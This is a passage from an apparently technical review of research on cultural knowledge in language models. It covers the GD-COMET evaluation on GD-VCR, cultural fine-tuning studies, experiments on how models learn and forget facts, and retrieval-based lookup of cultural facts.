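COMET averaged 2.12 out of 3 for cultural relevance without any cultural training. Many inferences hold everywhere, such as that someone who eats is hungry, and the scale doesn't distinguish these from inferences specific to Nigeria or Iran. A high score could therefore come largely from inferences that fit any country.

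The test also favored GD-COMET. Its categories match CANDLE's, and its concepts probably came from CANDLE too, so the students were mostly judging things that GD-COMET had seen in training and COMET hadn't. Each sentence named the country. The test included no Western country, so the ratings can't show whether the model became more even across regions.

### Using the inferences to answer questions about films

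Bhatia and Shwartz used the GD-VCR benchmark for their extrinsic evaluation, which measures whether knowledge helps on a separate task. *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR as a counterpart to VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), a large set of multiple-choice questions about stills from mostly Western films. GD-VCR has 886 questions about 328 images from Western, South Asian, East Asian and African films and television. A typical question is why someone at a wedding is so happy. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

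People familiar with each region wrote the questions and right answers, and a question stayed only if at least two of three checkers from the region approved it. The writers had to use ordinary English instead of regional names, so that a model wouldn't fail just because it didn't know a rare word. The wrong answers were taken from the right answers to other questions in VCR. Only the right answer was written for the new images, which could have given it away, but a model that saw only the text scored just 35%.

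Yin and colleagues also tested why models do worse on images from outside the West. For some of the same images, they wrote easy questions that need no cultural knowledge, such as what a person is wearing. The model VisualBERT scored 6 points lower on East Asian images than on Western ones for the easy questions, and 16 points lower for the harder ones. For African images, the gaps were 9 and 26 points. This suggests that the model often recognized what was in the picture but failed to interpret it, and cultural knowledge ought to help with interpretation. These figures are rough because there were only 16 to 26 easy questions per region.

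GD-COMET can't process images, so Bhatia and Shwartz adapted the method in *VLC-BERT* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2022), which passes COMET's inferences to a model that can. For example, the question might be why a man is bowing in a still from a South Korean film.

1. A captioning program describes the image in a sentence, and another program picks out the main phrases, for example "man" and "office".
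2. The system joins the question, these phrases and the name of the country. Bhatia and Shwartz took the country from Wikipedia.
3. GD-COMET writes five inferences under each of the 34 relations, or 170 in all. One might be that the man wants to apologize.
4. The system turns the inferences into full sentences and keeps those closest in meaning to the question.
5. It converts each remaining sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines the vectors into one.
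6. An image-and-text model, VL-BERT, receives this vector together with the question, the regions of the image and a possible answer. It scores each of the four answers, and the highest score wins.

In simplified form, the combined vector in step 5 is

F = α₀q + α₁c₁ + … + αₖcₖ,

where c₁ to cₖ stand for the inferences, q stands for the question, and the weights α add up to 1. The system learns during training how to set the weights. Ravi and colleagues included q as a way out: if none of the inferences is useful, the system can put nearly all the weight on the question and ignore them.

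Bhatia and Shwartz trained the whole system on VCR, with every image tagged "North America", and then tested it on GD-VCR without further training. VL-BERT was therefore trained on no inferences about Somalia or India. It had to learn from American films how to use inferences, and then apply this to inferences about other places. Since the system receives the country's name during the test, a good score doesn't show that it can identify where a scene is set, or that it no longer defaults to a Western setting when no country is named.

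### What the scores were

Bhatia and Shwartz compared VL-BERT on its own with three versions that received inferences from GD-BART, COMET or GD-COMET. These three versions had the same captions and country names. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Questions | No inferences | GD-BART | COMET | GD-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 886 | 58.63 | 52.69 | 59.59 | 63.51 |
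| West | 275 | 65.27 | 57.69 | 66.78 | 69.93 |
| South Asia | 221 | 64.92 | 54.35 | 64.25 | 68.17 |
| Africa | 108 | 58.17 | 51.87 | 57.71 | 64.81 |
| East Asia | 282 | 47.88 | 41.87 | 49.64 | 53.07 |

Inferences from ordinary COMET added only about one point overall, and accuracy fell slightly for South Asia and Africa. ViLBERT, an older model without such inferences, had scored 59.99% in Yin and colleagues' test, about the same as the version with COMET. GD-COMET did better than COMET in every region and by 3.92 points overall.

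GD-BART's score is the most surprising. The model was trained on the same CANDLE sentences as GD-COMET, yet VL-BERT scored six points lower with GD-BART's inferences than with none. Bhatia and Shwartz conclude that training on structured knowledge is important for producing relevant inferences, meaning that the ATOMIC-2020 training is needed as well. This fits Hwang and colleagues' idea that such training teaches a model an "interface" for expressing what it has stored. GD-BART had been trained to fill gaps in sentences and had never seen a label like xIntent. Given a question and that label, it probably wrote little of use, whatever facts its parameters held.

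Accuracy fell by 7.6 points even on Western images, so a lack of cultural facts can't be the main problem. It's less clear why poor inferences lowered accuracy when the system could in principle ignore them. Perhaps it learned from VCR to rely on patterns in GD-BART's output that didn't hold for the new images. GD-BART's regional figures average 51.1% when weighted by number of questions, which doesn't match its total, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

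To tell whether training on CANDLE alone helps or hurts, one would need to compare GD-BART's low score with that of plain BART, trained on neither collection. If plain BART also scored about 53%, the whole deficit would come from the missing ATOMIC-2020 training. If it scored 58%, the CANDLE training would have made the inferences worse, and the later ATOMIC-2020 training would have reversed that effect.

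Bhatia and Shwartz also show three cases where GD-COMET's inferences look sensible. It linked a girl's henna in Somalia with marriage, folded palms at an Indian festival with a greeting, and a bow in South Korea with an apology. In the South Korean case, only the GD-COMET version chose the right answer. The method was meant to produce inferences like these, which go from a custom to what someone means or wants. But Koreans also bow to greet and to thank people. A model that had only linked "South Korea" and "bow" with "apology" would get this question right and many others wrong. Three chosen examples aren't enough to distinguish such a link from a better understanding.

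### Did the gap between regions close?

GD-COMET's higher accuracy doesn't by itself mean that it is less biased. If bias means a regional gap, one has to compare the improvement in the West with the improvement elsewhere. From COMET to GD-COMET, accuracy rose by 3.15 points for the West, 3.92 for South Asia, 7.10 for Africa and 3.43 for East Asia. Subtracting each region's accuracy from that of the West gives the gaps:

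| Gap to the West (points) | No inferences | GD-BART | COMET | GD-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.53 | 1.76 |
| Africa | 7.10 | 5.82 | 9.07 | 5.12 |
| East Asia | 17.39 | 15.82 | 17.14 | 16.86 |

The gap between the West and East Asia, by far the largest, barely shrank, from 17.14 to 16.86 points. The gap with Africa shrank by almost four points. The gap with South Asia was smaller with GD-COMET than with COMET, but larger than with no inferences. GD-BART had the smallest East Asian gap, but only because it did so badly on Western images.

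The three non-Western regions together gained 4.3 points and the West gained 3.2, so most of the improvement was shared, and the non-Western regions gained only about one point more. This isn't necessarily a failure of the method, because CANDLE also covers countries such as Germany and the United States, and knowledge about them could help with Western films. A user in Seoul is better served by a system that is right 53% of the time than by one that is right 50%, even if a user in Chicago gains as much. But this is an improvement in general accuracy, and Bhatia and Shwartz's conclusion that they have made a step towards "more inclusive" AI needs more evidence than that.

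Equal accuracy may not be the right target on this benchmark either. Yin and colleagues gave 40 questions per region to people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who scored 91% on the West, 93% on South Asia, 88% on Africa and 83% on East Asia. The East Asian questions may be harder, or these people may have lacked the cultural knowledge, as the models did. Scores from people in East Asia would help decide between these explanations, but the human test didn't include any.

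### How much of this could be chance?

If a model's true accuracy is p and there are n independent questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For GD-COMET, this is 1.6 points on all 886 questions, 2.8 for the West, 3.1 for South Asia, 4.6 for Africa and 3.0 for East Asia.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If d is the share of such questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d / n). Bhatia and Shwartz don't report d. If it is 0.2, the standard error of the overall difference is 1.5 points. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, d is about 0.47 and the standard error is 2.3 points. The gain of 3.92 points is therefore between 1.7 and 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence isn't strong.

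The separate training runs are more encouraging, because the worst GD-COMET run beat the best COMET run by 2.8 points. GD-COMET's three overall scores were 62.64, 62.87 and 65.01, and COMET's were 59.25, 59.71 and 59.82. These runs seem to have repeated the training of the image model but not of GD-COMET, since the paper describes only one GD-COMET. A second GD-COMET, trained on the same data in a different random order, might do better or worse.

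The changes in the regional gaps are far too small for this benchmark to measure. With d at 0.2, the change in the gap between the West and East Asia has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The observed change of 0.28 is compatible with no effect, with a gap that closed by seven points, and with one that widened by nearly as much. This result doesn't show that cultural training can't narrow the gap, because the benchmark would have missed anything but a large effect.

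Africa's gain of 7.10 points amounts to fewer than eight of 108 questions. It exceeds the West's gain by 3.95 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. COMET's best run on African images and GD-COMET's worst both scored 62.0%. The standard errors are probably all too low, because they were calculated as if the questions were independent, when several often concern the same image (the 108 African questions come from only 40 images).

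### What the comparison leaves out

Even if the overall gain of 3.92 points is real, it might not come from the cultural content of CANDLE. GD-COMET had up to 50 more passes of training than COMET, on 770,000 short general statements in plain English. ATOMIC-2020 also consists of short general statements, so practice with any text of this type might prepare BART for it, whether or not the text is about culture.

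The experiment lacked a control model, which would be a copy of BART-Large given the same amount of extra training on non-cultural text, then the same ATOMIC-2020 training and the same test. A natural choice of text would be 770,000 sentences of similar length about animals, tools and weather. If that model also scored about 63%, the cultural facts would have contributed very little, whereas a score near COMET's 59.6% would make them the likely cause of the gain. The existing results can't separate these possibilities, because one would expect a similar gain in all regions from either generally better training or a knowledge base that covers all regions.

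The human ratings give some support to the cultural explanation, since general practice with short sentences wouldn't obviously make inferences about Nigerian clothes more relevant. But relevance and linguistic accuracy rose together in all five countries, so the student raters may partly have been rewarding better-written inferences. The two evaluations also overlap very little. GD-VCR includes no Southeast Asian or Arab films, and its African images are mainly from East Africa, so the ratings for Indonesia and Nigeria have no real counterpart in it.

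Bhatia and Shwartz acknowledge several limits. They think recording that a concept exists in a culture isn't enough, and that future collections should capture how people there perceive and interpret it. They would also like more text-only tests, because most of the suitable ones involved images. They warn that GD-COMET may repeat stereotypes from CANDLE or neglect cultures that CANDLE covers poorly. Nguyen and colleagues had cautioned that CANDLE's output shouldn't be used in other applications "without further thorough review". The only filter Bhatia and Shwartz report is the score threshold, and that score measures how interesting an assertion is, not whether it is true.

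## Does further training on cultural data improve today's language models?

GD-COMET came from a period when most language models performed a single task, so researchers could train a model on cultural text first and on its task afterwards. A chat model instead takes its task from the user's prompt, and its developers follow pretraining with several rounds of post-training. They usually fine-tune the model on instructions with good answers, then on preferences between answers (alignment), and more recently on worked solutions to hard problems (reasoning). Cultural data added to a finished chat model comes after all these stages, so no later stage will overwrite it, but training on it can overwrite what the model learned before.

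Changing every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's square tables of parameters, with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. (This leaves out a scaling constant.) With d = 4,096 and r = 64, W contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 524,000. The pair is called an adapter, and a developer can remove it or swap it for another.

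### Early attempts with facts, opinions and conversations

Shi and colleagues tried CultureBank as training data in 2024. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, on 9,402 descriptors, and then on questions and answers built from about 2,000 descriptors that the model had handled poorly. For the test, a language model turned each held-out descriptor into a question a client might ask. For example, the descriptor about Japan's lack of tipping became a question about which gesture to use to say "thank you" there. GPT-4 judged how well each answer reflected the original descriptor. Llama 2's score rose from 62.5 to 64.7, and Mixtral's rose from 66.9 to 67.5. A second version of Mixtral, trained in the last step on pairs of better and worse answers, scored 68.7.

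These gains are small, and they didn't all carry over to other tests. In CultureNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer is the one Americans or Indians gave. The first version of Mixtral improved from 59.9 to 61.5 on the American answers and from 60.8 to 61.3 on the Indian ones. The second version, which had done best on CultureBank's questions, fell to 56.3 and 55.4.

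Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, trained on opinions instead of facts. They took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll, with typical answers from nine cultures. GPT-4 reworded the questions, and the answers stayed the same. At least one rewording changed the meaning, replacing making one's parents proud with bringing them "vanity". The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for each culture, at a cost of $6 per model, and tested it on 59 datasets for detecting offensive language, spam, bias and similar content. The separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, while a single model for all nine cultures beat it by a little over 4%. The same method improved Llama 2 70B by 2.17%. About 500 reworded questions worked best, and scores fell with 1,000.

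It isn't obvious why a Turkish person's views on family should help a model recognize Turkish spam. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on newer models and concluded that the survey data made them better at following instructions, but not necessarily at understanding cultural values. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the offensive texts and raises few false alarms. Survey training raised the score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training, from 23.8 to 27.2, but lowered the chat version's score from 30.0 to 28.0. Yet both versions gave far fewer answers that were nonsensical or in the wrong format. For the chat version, the share fell from 21.2% to 10.8%.

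They also trained one adapter per culture and tested each adapter on every culture. If Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of adapter j on texts from culture i, then

D = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

equals 1 when no adapter does better on a culture than that culture's own. Llama's chat version scored 0.76 with survey data alone and 0.89 with NormAd's short stories added. Two other models improved by only 0.02. Adding Wikipedia articles on top of the stories took all three back to or below their scores with survey data alone, so more cultural text doesn't reliably make the adapters more distinct. D also has a flaw, because ten identical adapters would score 1 as well.

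Conversations may be a better training format than survey answers. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B play both sides of everyday encounters in five countries, such as a mentor and a student discussing a project. They trained smaller models on these conversations and on notes about each speaker's intentions. Six of the seven models then gave answers closer to those of survey respondents, while the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 moved slightly further away. However, this is evidence about values, and a model can match a country's opinions without knowing everyday facts, such as what people there eat for breakfast.

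### How much cultural text the later training stages contain

In June 2026, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *The Culture Funnel* that part of the problem lies in the data for post-training. They had a language model, Command A, label 5.6 million texts from ten datasets by subject, task, any country the text depended on, and whether the text was cultural. A text could be cultural because it concerned facts, attitudes, stereotypes or behaviour in a particular situation, or because it had more general cultural content. The table shows the percentage of cultural texts in one dataset from each training stage, overall and for some of the eleven subjects.

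| Cultural texts (%) | Pretraining (CulturaX) | Instructions (Dolci) | Alignment (UltraFeedback) | Reasoning (OpenThoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 65.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| Humanities and arts | 88.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 26.0 |
| Social sciences | 87.3 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| General | 74.2 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 7.6 |
| Medicine | 30.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

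Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in cultural share, but the share is larger in the alignment set than in the instruction set. This is probably because mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction examples they labelled and only 4% of the alignment examples. It makes up 89% of the reasoning set. However, the choice of subjects explains only part of the decline. If the instruction set covered the eleven subjects in the same proportions as the pretraining sample, about 26% of it would be cultural, still far below the pretraining sample's 65%.

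The researchers' method probably exaggerates the drop in these shares. Command A read whole documents from the pretraining data but only the user's prompts from the other datasets, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request. The pretraining sample also included up to 10,000 documents for each of about 80 languages but only 100,000 in English, so it is much more multilingual than the web.

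The "cultural" category is loosely defined. The researchers' instructions count a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean as cultural, but not "Tell me about Mount Everest". Almost 95% of translation tasks were labelled cultural, although a model may not learn about any customs from them. Annotators also disagreed about the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three human annotators scored between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language, and Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the fall from 65% to under 1% is too large to be only noise.

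### Training on the cultural part, or labelling it

If post-training contains too little cultural data, one could add more. Sahu and colleagues translated about 50,000 English instruction prompts into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples. They then continued training Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the 474,800 examples with a cultural label.

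In a separate experiment, they started from the version of Tiny Aya that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on all 3.1 million examples and another on the same examples with the labels attached.

Besides NormAd and BLEnD, they used a set of mathematics problems in eleven languages (MGSM), a multilingual exam (Global MMLU) and BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for QA. A typical BBQ item pairs a text about two people from different social groups with a question that invites a stereotype. In one item, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh both came to a courthouse for a hearing, and the question is who abstains from drugs. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is that one can't tell. In other items the text does contain the answer, and the model has to give it even if it contradicts the stereotype.

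| Accuracy (%) | NormAd | BLEnD | Mathematics | Exam | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| Change after training on the cultural part | +0.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Pretrained model after training on all the data | 65.4 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Change when the data carry labels | +8.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +6.0 |

Training on the cultural part barely improved the model's scores on the cultural tests and made it worse at mathematics. The results look slightly better in English, where NormAd scores rose by 1.2 or 3.4 points depending on whether the model reasoned step by step. But on BLEnD's English questions, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 66.5% for the United States and fell from 31.3% to 27.8% for Ethiopia, widening the gap between the two countries by about seven points.

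The choice of data may explain the poor result. The 474,800 examples probably come from only about 7,500 English prompts, since the rest are translations, and many of those prompts may be "cultural" only in the loose sense above. Sahu and colleagues suggest that data written specifically to teach culture might work better than data filtered from a general collection. Their experiment doesn't show that a lack of cultural text in post-training causes models' cultural mistakes. A direct test would hold the amount of training constant and vary only the share of cultural data.

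The labels did better. For a request to write a formal email to a boss in Korea, they would record that the task is writing, that the cultural element is behaviour in a situation, and that the place is Korea. The researchers put the labels at the end of the prompt and again at the start of the answer. They then removed all the labels from half of the prompts, and some of the labels from the others, so the model had to learn to write the missing ones itself. If x is the question, m the labels and y the answer, the model learns

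P(m, y | x) = P(m | x) · P(y | x, m).

The model first classifies the question and then uses that classification to answer it. In a NormAd story about a guest who brings pastries to a friend in Zimbabwe, the labels put the country and the kind of judgement directly before the answer. This may prompt the model to apply what it has already learned about Zimbabwe. On BLEnD, a label that reads "Korea" doesn't help, because it contains no information about what Korean children eat at school. This would explain why behaviour improved and recall didn't, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

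Some of the appendix results support it. When Sahu and colleagues trained a model only on English data and had it answer NormAd's English questions immediately, labels raised its score from 48.2% to 64.0%. But the model without labels reached 69.2% when it reasoned step by step first, so it evidently already had much of the necessary knowledge. With step-by-step reasoning, labels lowered the multilingual model's score from 68.6% to 64.7%. This is a serious limitation, since many current models reason before they answer.

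The six-point gain on BBQ is also weak evidence about culture. Scores rose in all eleven categories, including age and disability, and the labelled model's 47.3% is well below Tiny Aya Global's 67.0%. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so the labels may mainly have helped a weak model answer this kind of question. The labels also recorded the subject and the task, so one can't tell whether the cultural label made the difference. Each result comes from a single training run.

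### Do cultures interfere with each other?

Li and colleagues found that one model for nine cultures did worse than nine separate models, perhaps because the cultures' answers to the same question conflict. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, give the example of the "OK" hand sign, which is friendly in the United States and offensive in Turkey. They also suspected that survey answers are too remote from tasks such as detecting hate speech. Their system, CultureManager, tries to solve both problems:

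1. GPT-4o reads a few unlabelled examples of the task and writes web searches about the culture, such as one on how Spanish people express disapproval on social media.
2. A search program finds pages, and GPT-4o summarizes them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into about 1,000 training examples per culture, in the same format as the task.
4. The researchers train a separate LoRA adapter for each culture.
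5. When a new text arrives, the model decides which culture it belongs to and switches on that adapter, or none.

The table gives average F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks per culture. "Survey data" means the reworded questions from CultureLLM.

| Culture | No extra training | Survey data, separate models | Survey data, one model | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
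| Bengali | 48.2 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

CultureManager has the highest score in every row, but the evidence for interference is mixed. With survey data, the single model did better than the separate ones for three of the five cultures. With the original 50 questions and no rewordings, the separate models did better for four. The best evidence for interference is that when Zhang and colleagues trained one model on all of CultureManager's own data, performance dropped by more than it had with survey data. They attribute this to the variety of task formats, so the formats may have interfered with each other as much as the cultures did.

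Matching the data to the task seems to help more clearly, though it's uncertain how much of the benefit is cultural. Much of the Chinese gain comes from spam detection, which has little to do with customs. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B on CulturalBench, where a model marks statements about a country's culture as true or false. On the German questions, CultureManager raised F1 from 30.3 to 62.9. But training on German survey answers raised it to 59.2, and a survey about values should contain few of the facts being tested. Most of the German gain may therefore have come from practice at giving short, definite answers.

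The advantage can nearly disappear in a larger model. With Llama 3.3 70B, CultureManager scored 67.6 on the Arabic tasks, and the untrained model scored 67.2 with a carefully written prompt. On the Bengali tasks, however, CultureManager scored 50.7 and the untrained model only 33.0.

Training on data that match a task too narrowly can also make a model worse. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 0.756 to 0.690 when Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned only on "trap" questions, which test whether a model respects a taboo in a realistic situation. The model began to overreact to sensitive words regardless of context, which caused the drop. Fine-tuning on data that weren't limited to such questions narrowed the gap between knowing a taboo and acting on it.

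### Why a model can learn a sentence and fail to use it

All of these methods rely on a model's ability to use the content of the text it trains on. Three experiments from 2026 tested this ability under controlled conditions. Two of them used invented facts that couldn't have been in the models' pretraining data.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) taught made-up countries and capitals to two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M. One copy first saw 1,000 capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other saw the same capitals in five forms, including a question and a short dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals only as statements, and both could complete "The capital of X is" more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen in training, the copy first trained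 on five forms was right 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%.

The second copy was still at zero after four times as much training on the new capitals. In a related run, changing the end of the list entry from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%. The model had evidently learned the facts but could retrieve them only through wording close to the original. The earlier practice helped even when it covered currencies instead of capitals, and to a lesser degree when all of its answers were wrong. It therefore seems to have taught the model a way to retrieve facts, much like the "interface" that Hwang and colleagues suspected COMET training provides.

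A chat model has already been trained on many questions, lists and dialogues, so it would probably not fail this badly. But cultural tests require a model to handle more than a change of punctuation. In a NormAd story about a dinner guest, for example, the model has to recognize that a rule applies without being asked what the rule is.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, came closer to this with Qwen3 4B, a more recent model. One of their invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model either on the same sentence in two formats or on 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked about it, applied it to a situation or contrasted it with ordinary metals. One test question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded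 answers both leniently, accepting any that contained the fact, and strictly, accepting only the right conclusion. After training on the repeated sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the model often stated the fact without drawing the conclusion. Varied examples reduced the difference to 3 or 4 points. Training on only rewordings and simple questions, with no worked applications, reduced it to 5.4 points.

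A model seems to need variety in its training data, and some cultural datasets preserve more of it than others. CultureBank and MANGO merge similar statements into one sentence, which makes lookup easier but removes that variety. CANDLE still has roughly 18 sentences per cluster, so training on the sentences preserves some of it. CultureLLM's best result also came with about ten rewordings per question. Its results declined at twenty, but this doesn't contradict O'Neill and colleagues, because the rewordings only swapped words and sentence structures and never applied the opinion to anything.

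A model may recall a fact well but be unable to build on it in further training. Mehri and Schütze (2026) call such facts "inert". In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, so that Paris was paired with "crab" because it is in Europe. They trained models on some of the cities without mentioning continents, then tested whether the models also paired Munich, a city left out of this training, with "crab". Across eleven models and 70 such relations, success depended less on how well the model recalled the original fact than on how it had stored it. To test how a fact was stored, they used a simple classifier that tries to predict "Europe" from the model's internal numbers for "Munich". The more often the classifier succeeded for a relation, the better the model extended the new pairings to cases left out of the training,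 with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model.

The experiments didn't test customs, but the same failure could occur with them. A model might correctly recall for thirty countries whether guests take off their shoes, then learn something new about some of the shoe-removing countries and fail to extend it to the others. The correlation doesn't prove that the way a model stores a fact determines whether it can generalize from it, nor does it show how developers could make a fact useful when the model can only recall it.

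Combining several cultural facts is harder still. *VIRAASAT* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on worked solutions to multi-step questions about Indian culture. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B got 89.1% of the intermediate steps right, but only 36.7% of complete solutions. When the worked solutions followed a stricter format that a program could check, it got 91.5% of the steps and 57.5% of complete solutions right. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in combining the steps.

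### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage abilities unrelated to the new data. The damage varies widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for particular skills lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. *C-Mining* (2026) describes cultural fine-tuning that barely changed Qwen2.5 7B's score on a multilingual exam, from 54.3% to 54.6%. Tiny Aya's five-point loss in mathematics falls between these two results.

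A lower score doesn't always mean that a model has lost knowledge. Gemma 2 scored 8.1 on a general exam after Adilazuarda and colleagues trained it on NormAd's stories alone, compared with 45.3 after training on survey data. They think the model had probably become worse at following instructions, which would lower its score even if it had lost no knowledge. A stable exam score can also hide losses, because multiple-choice questions wouldn't show that a model had become worse at writing emails or less likely to say that it doesn't know an answer.

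Teaching a model new facts can also make it lose ones it was taught earlier. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 4B twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught every fact by repeating a sentence, and 46% when they had used varied examples. Retention depended on how they taught the later facts. Teaching an early fact with varied examples did not protect it from ten later facts taught by repetition, after which the model answered only about 8% of questions on the early fact correctly. If this holds for customs, adding Korean customs by repetition could make a set of Nigerian customs unusable, even if the Nigerian ones were taught with varied examples.

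The forgotten facts hadn't disappeared completely. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact before training, just after it, and at the end of the experiment. When the model had been taught a fact by repetition but now failed every question about it, a median of 69% of the original increase in log probability remained. A model that answers a question about a custom wrongly after fine-tuning may therefore still contain a trace of the right answer.

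## Does looking cultural facts up at answer time work better than training on them?

Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), avoids this kind of forgetting because it doesn't change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, a program searches a collection of texts and adds the best matches to the prompt.

### How a lookup works

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) built a typical system for looking up cultural facts at answer time. One of their example questions is which fruit is most popular in the UK, with apple, durian, mango and orange as the options.

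1. Before any questions arrive, an embedding model turns each entry in the knowledge base into a vector, so that entries with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. The program rewrites the question as a search query. In the fruit example, it drops the instructions about how to format the answer. It can keep the four options or drop them too.
3. The embedding model turns the query into a vector as well, and the program fetches the five entries closest to it.
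4. The language model reads each entry and decides whether it is relevant and useful. The program discards the entries that fail. (Some versions skip this check.)
5. The program adds the remaining entries to the question, with an instruction to use background knowledge if they don't help, and the language model answers.

Systems usually measure closeness in step 3 by the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the entry's vector e,

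cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. An entry can be close to a question without helping to answer it. One entry from CultureBank describes people in the UK as importing, growing and eating fruit, "with a particular preference for tropical varieties". It could easily pass both the search and the relevance check, but it favours mango or durian over apple.

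Developers can correct an entry in the knowledge base by editing one line, whereas a model trained on that entry would need further training. But a lookup doesn't change the model, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has learned anything. If the search fails to match a user's question to an entry, the model gives each possible answer the same probability it had before, and its cultural defaults remain.

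### A knowledge base against a web search

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues merged four sources into a knowledge base of about 468,000 entries.

| Source | Entries | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | 239,376 | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | The mixed origins of Assamese culture |
| Cube | 198,896 | Names of dishes, landmarks and art forms | Gangan drumming is an art concept in Nigeria |
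| CultureBank | 22,990 | Practices described on TikTok and Reddit | Fruit in the UK |
| SeeGULL | 6,871 | Stereotypes of nationalities | A stereotype of Japanese people is that they are conventional |

The collection was less complete than its total size suggests. Cube supplies 42% of the entries but covers only eight countries, and only one of them, the United States, is among the ten in the researchers' BLEnD test. The United States also accounts for about 19% of the CultureAtlas entries and 25% of the CultureBank entries.

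The researchers tested three fairly small models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. For Gemini, they also tried a Google service that turns the prompt into a web search and adds text from the pages it finds. The other two models had no comparable service.

On about 34,000 BLEnD questions, Gemini scored best with web search and GPT-4o mini scored best with the knowledge base and no relevance check. OLMo did about as well without lookup as with its best lookup method. Across the three models, 80.5% of answers were right with the best version of the knowledge base, not significantly more than with no lookup (p = 0.09). With roughly 100,000 pairs of answers, the comparison was large enough to detect even a small benefit, so the average gain was probably well under one percentage point.

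Results on NormAd were similar. Web search again worked best for Gemini. The knowledge base helped GPT-4o mini when the prompt named only the country. When the prompt also stated a relevant value, such as respect and modesty, GPT-4o mini did best without lookup. Many of the fetched entries concerned the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, and the relevance check removed only some of them.

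Web search greatly improved Gemini's answers to BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, a country that models tend to cover poorly. Gemini scored 60.3% without help, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with web search. One question asks for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia and offers "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid" as options. Gemini chose Real Madrid, but with web search it found the right answer, "coffee", which is short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

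With some versions of the knowledge base, the model also answered correctly even though none of the retrieved entries mentioned Ethiopian Coffee. In one case, the only entry was about Ethiopian sport in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that it may have steered the model away from answers from other countries. The other three teams are from South Korea, Iran and Spain, so ruling them out is enough to find the right answer. A correct answer after a lookup therefore doesn't prove that the lookup supplied the fact.

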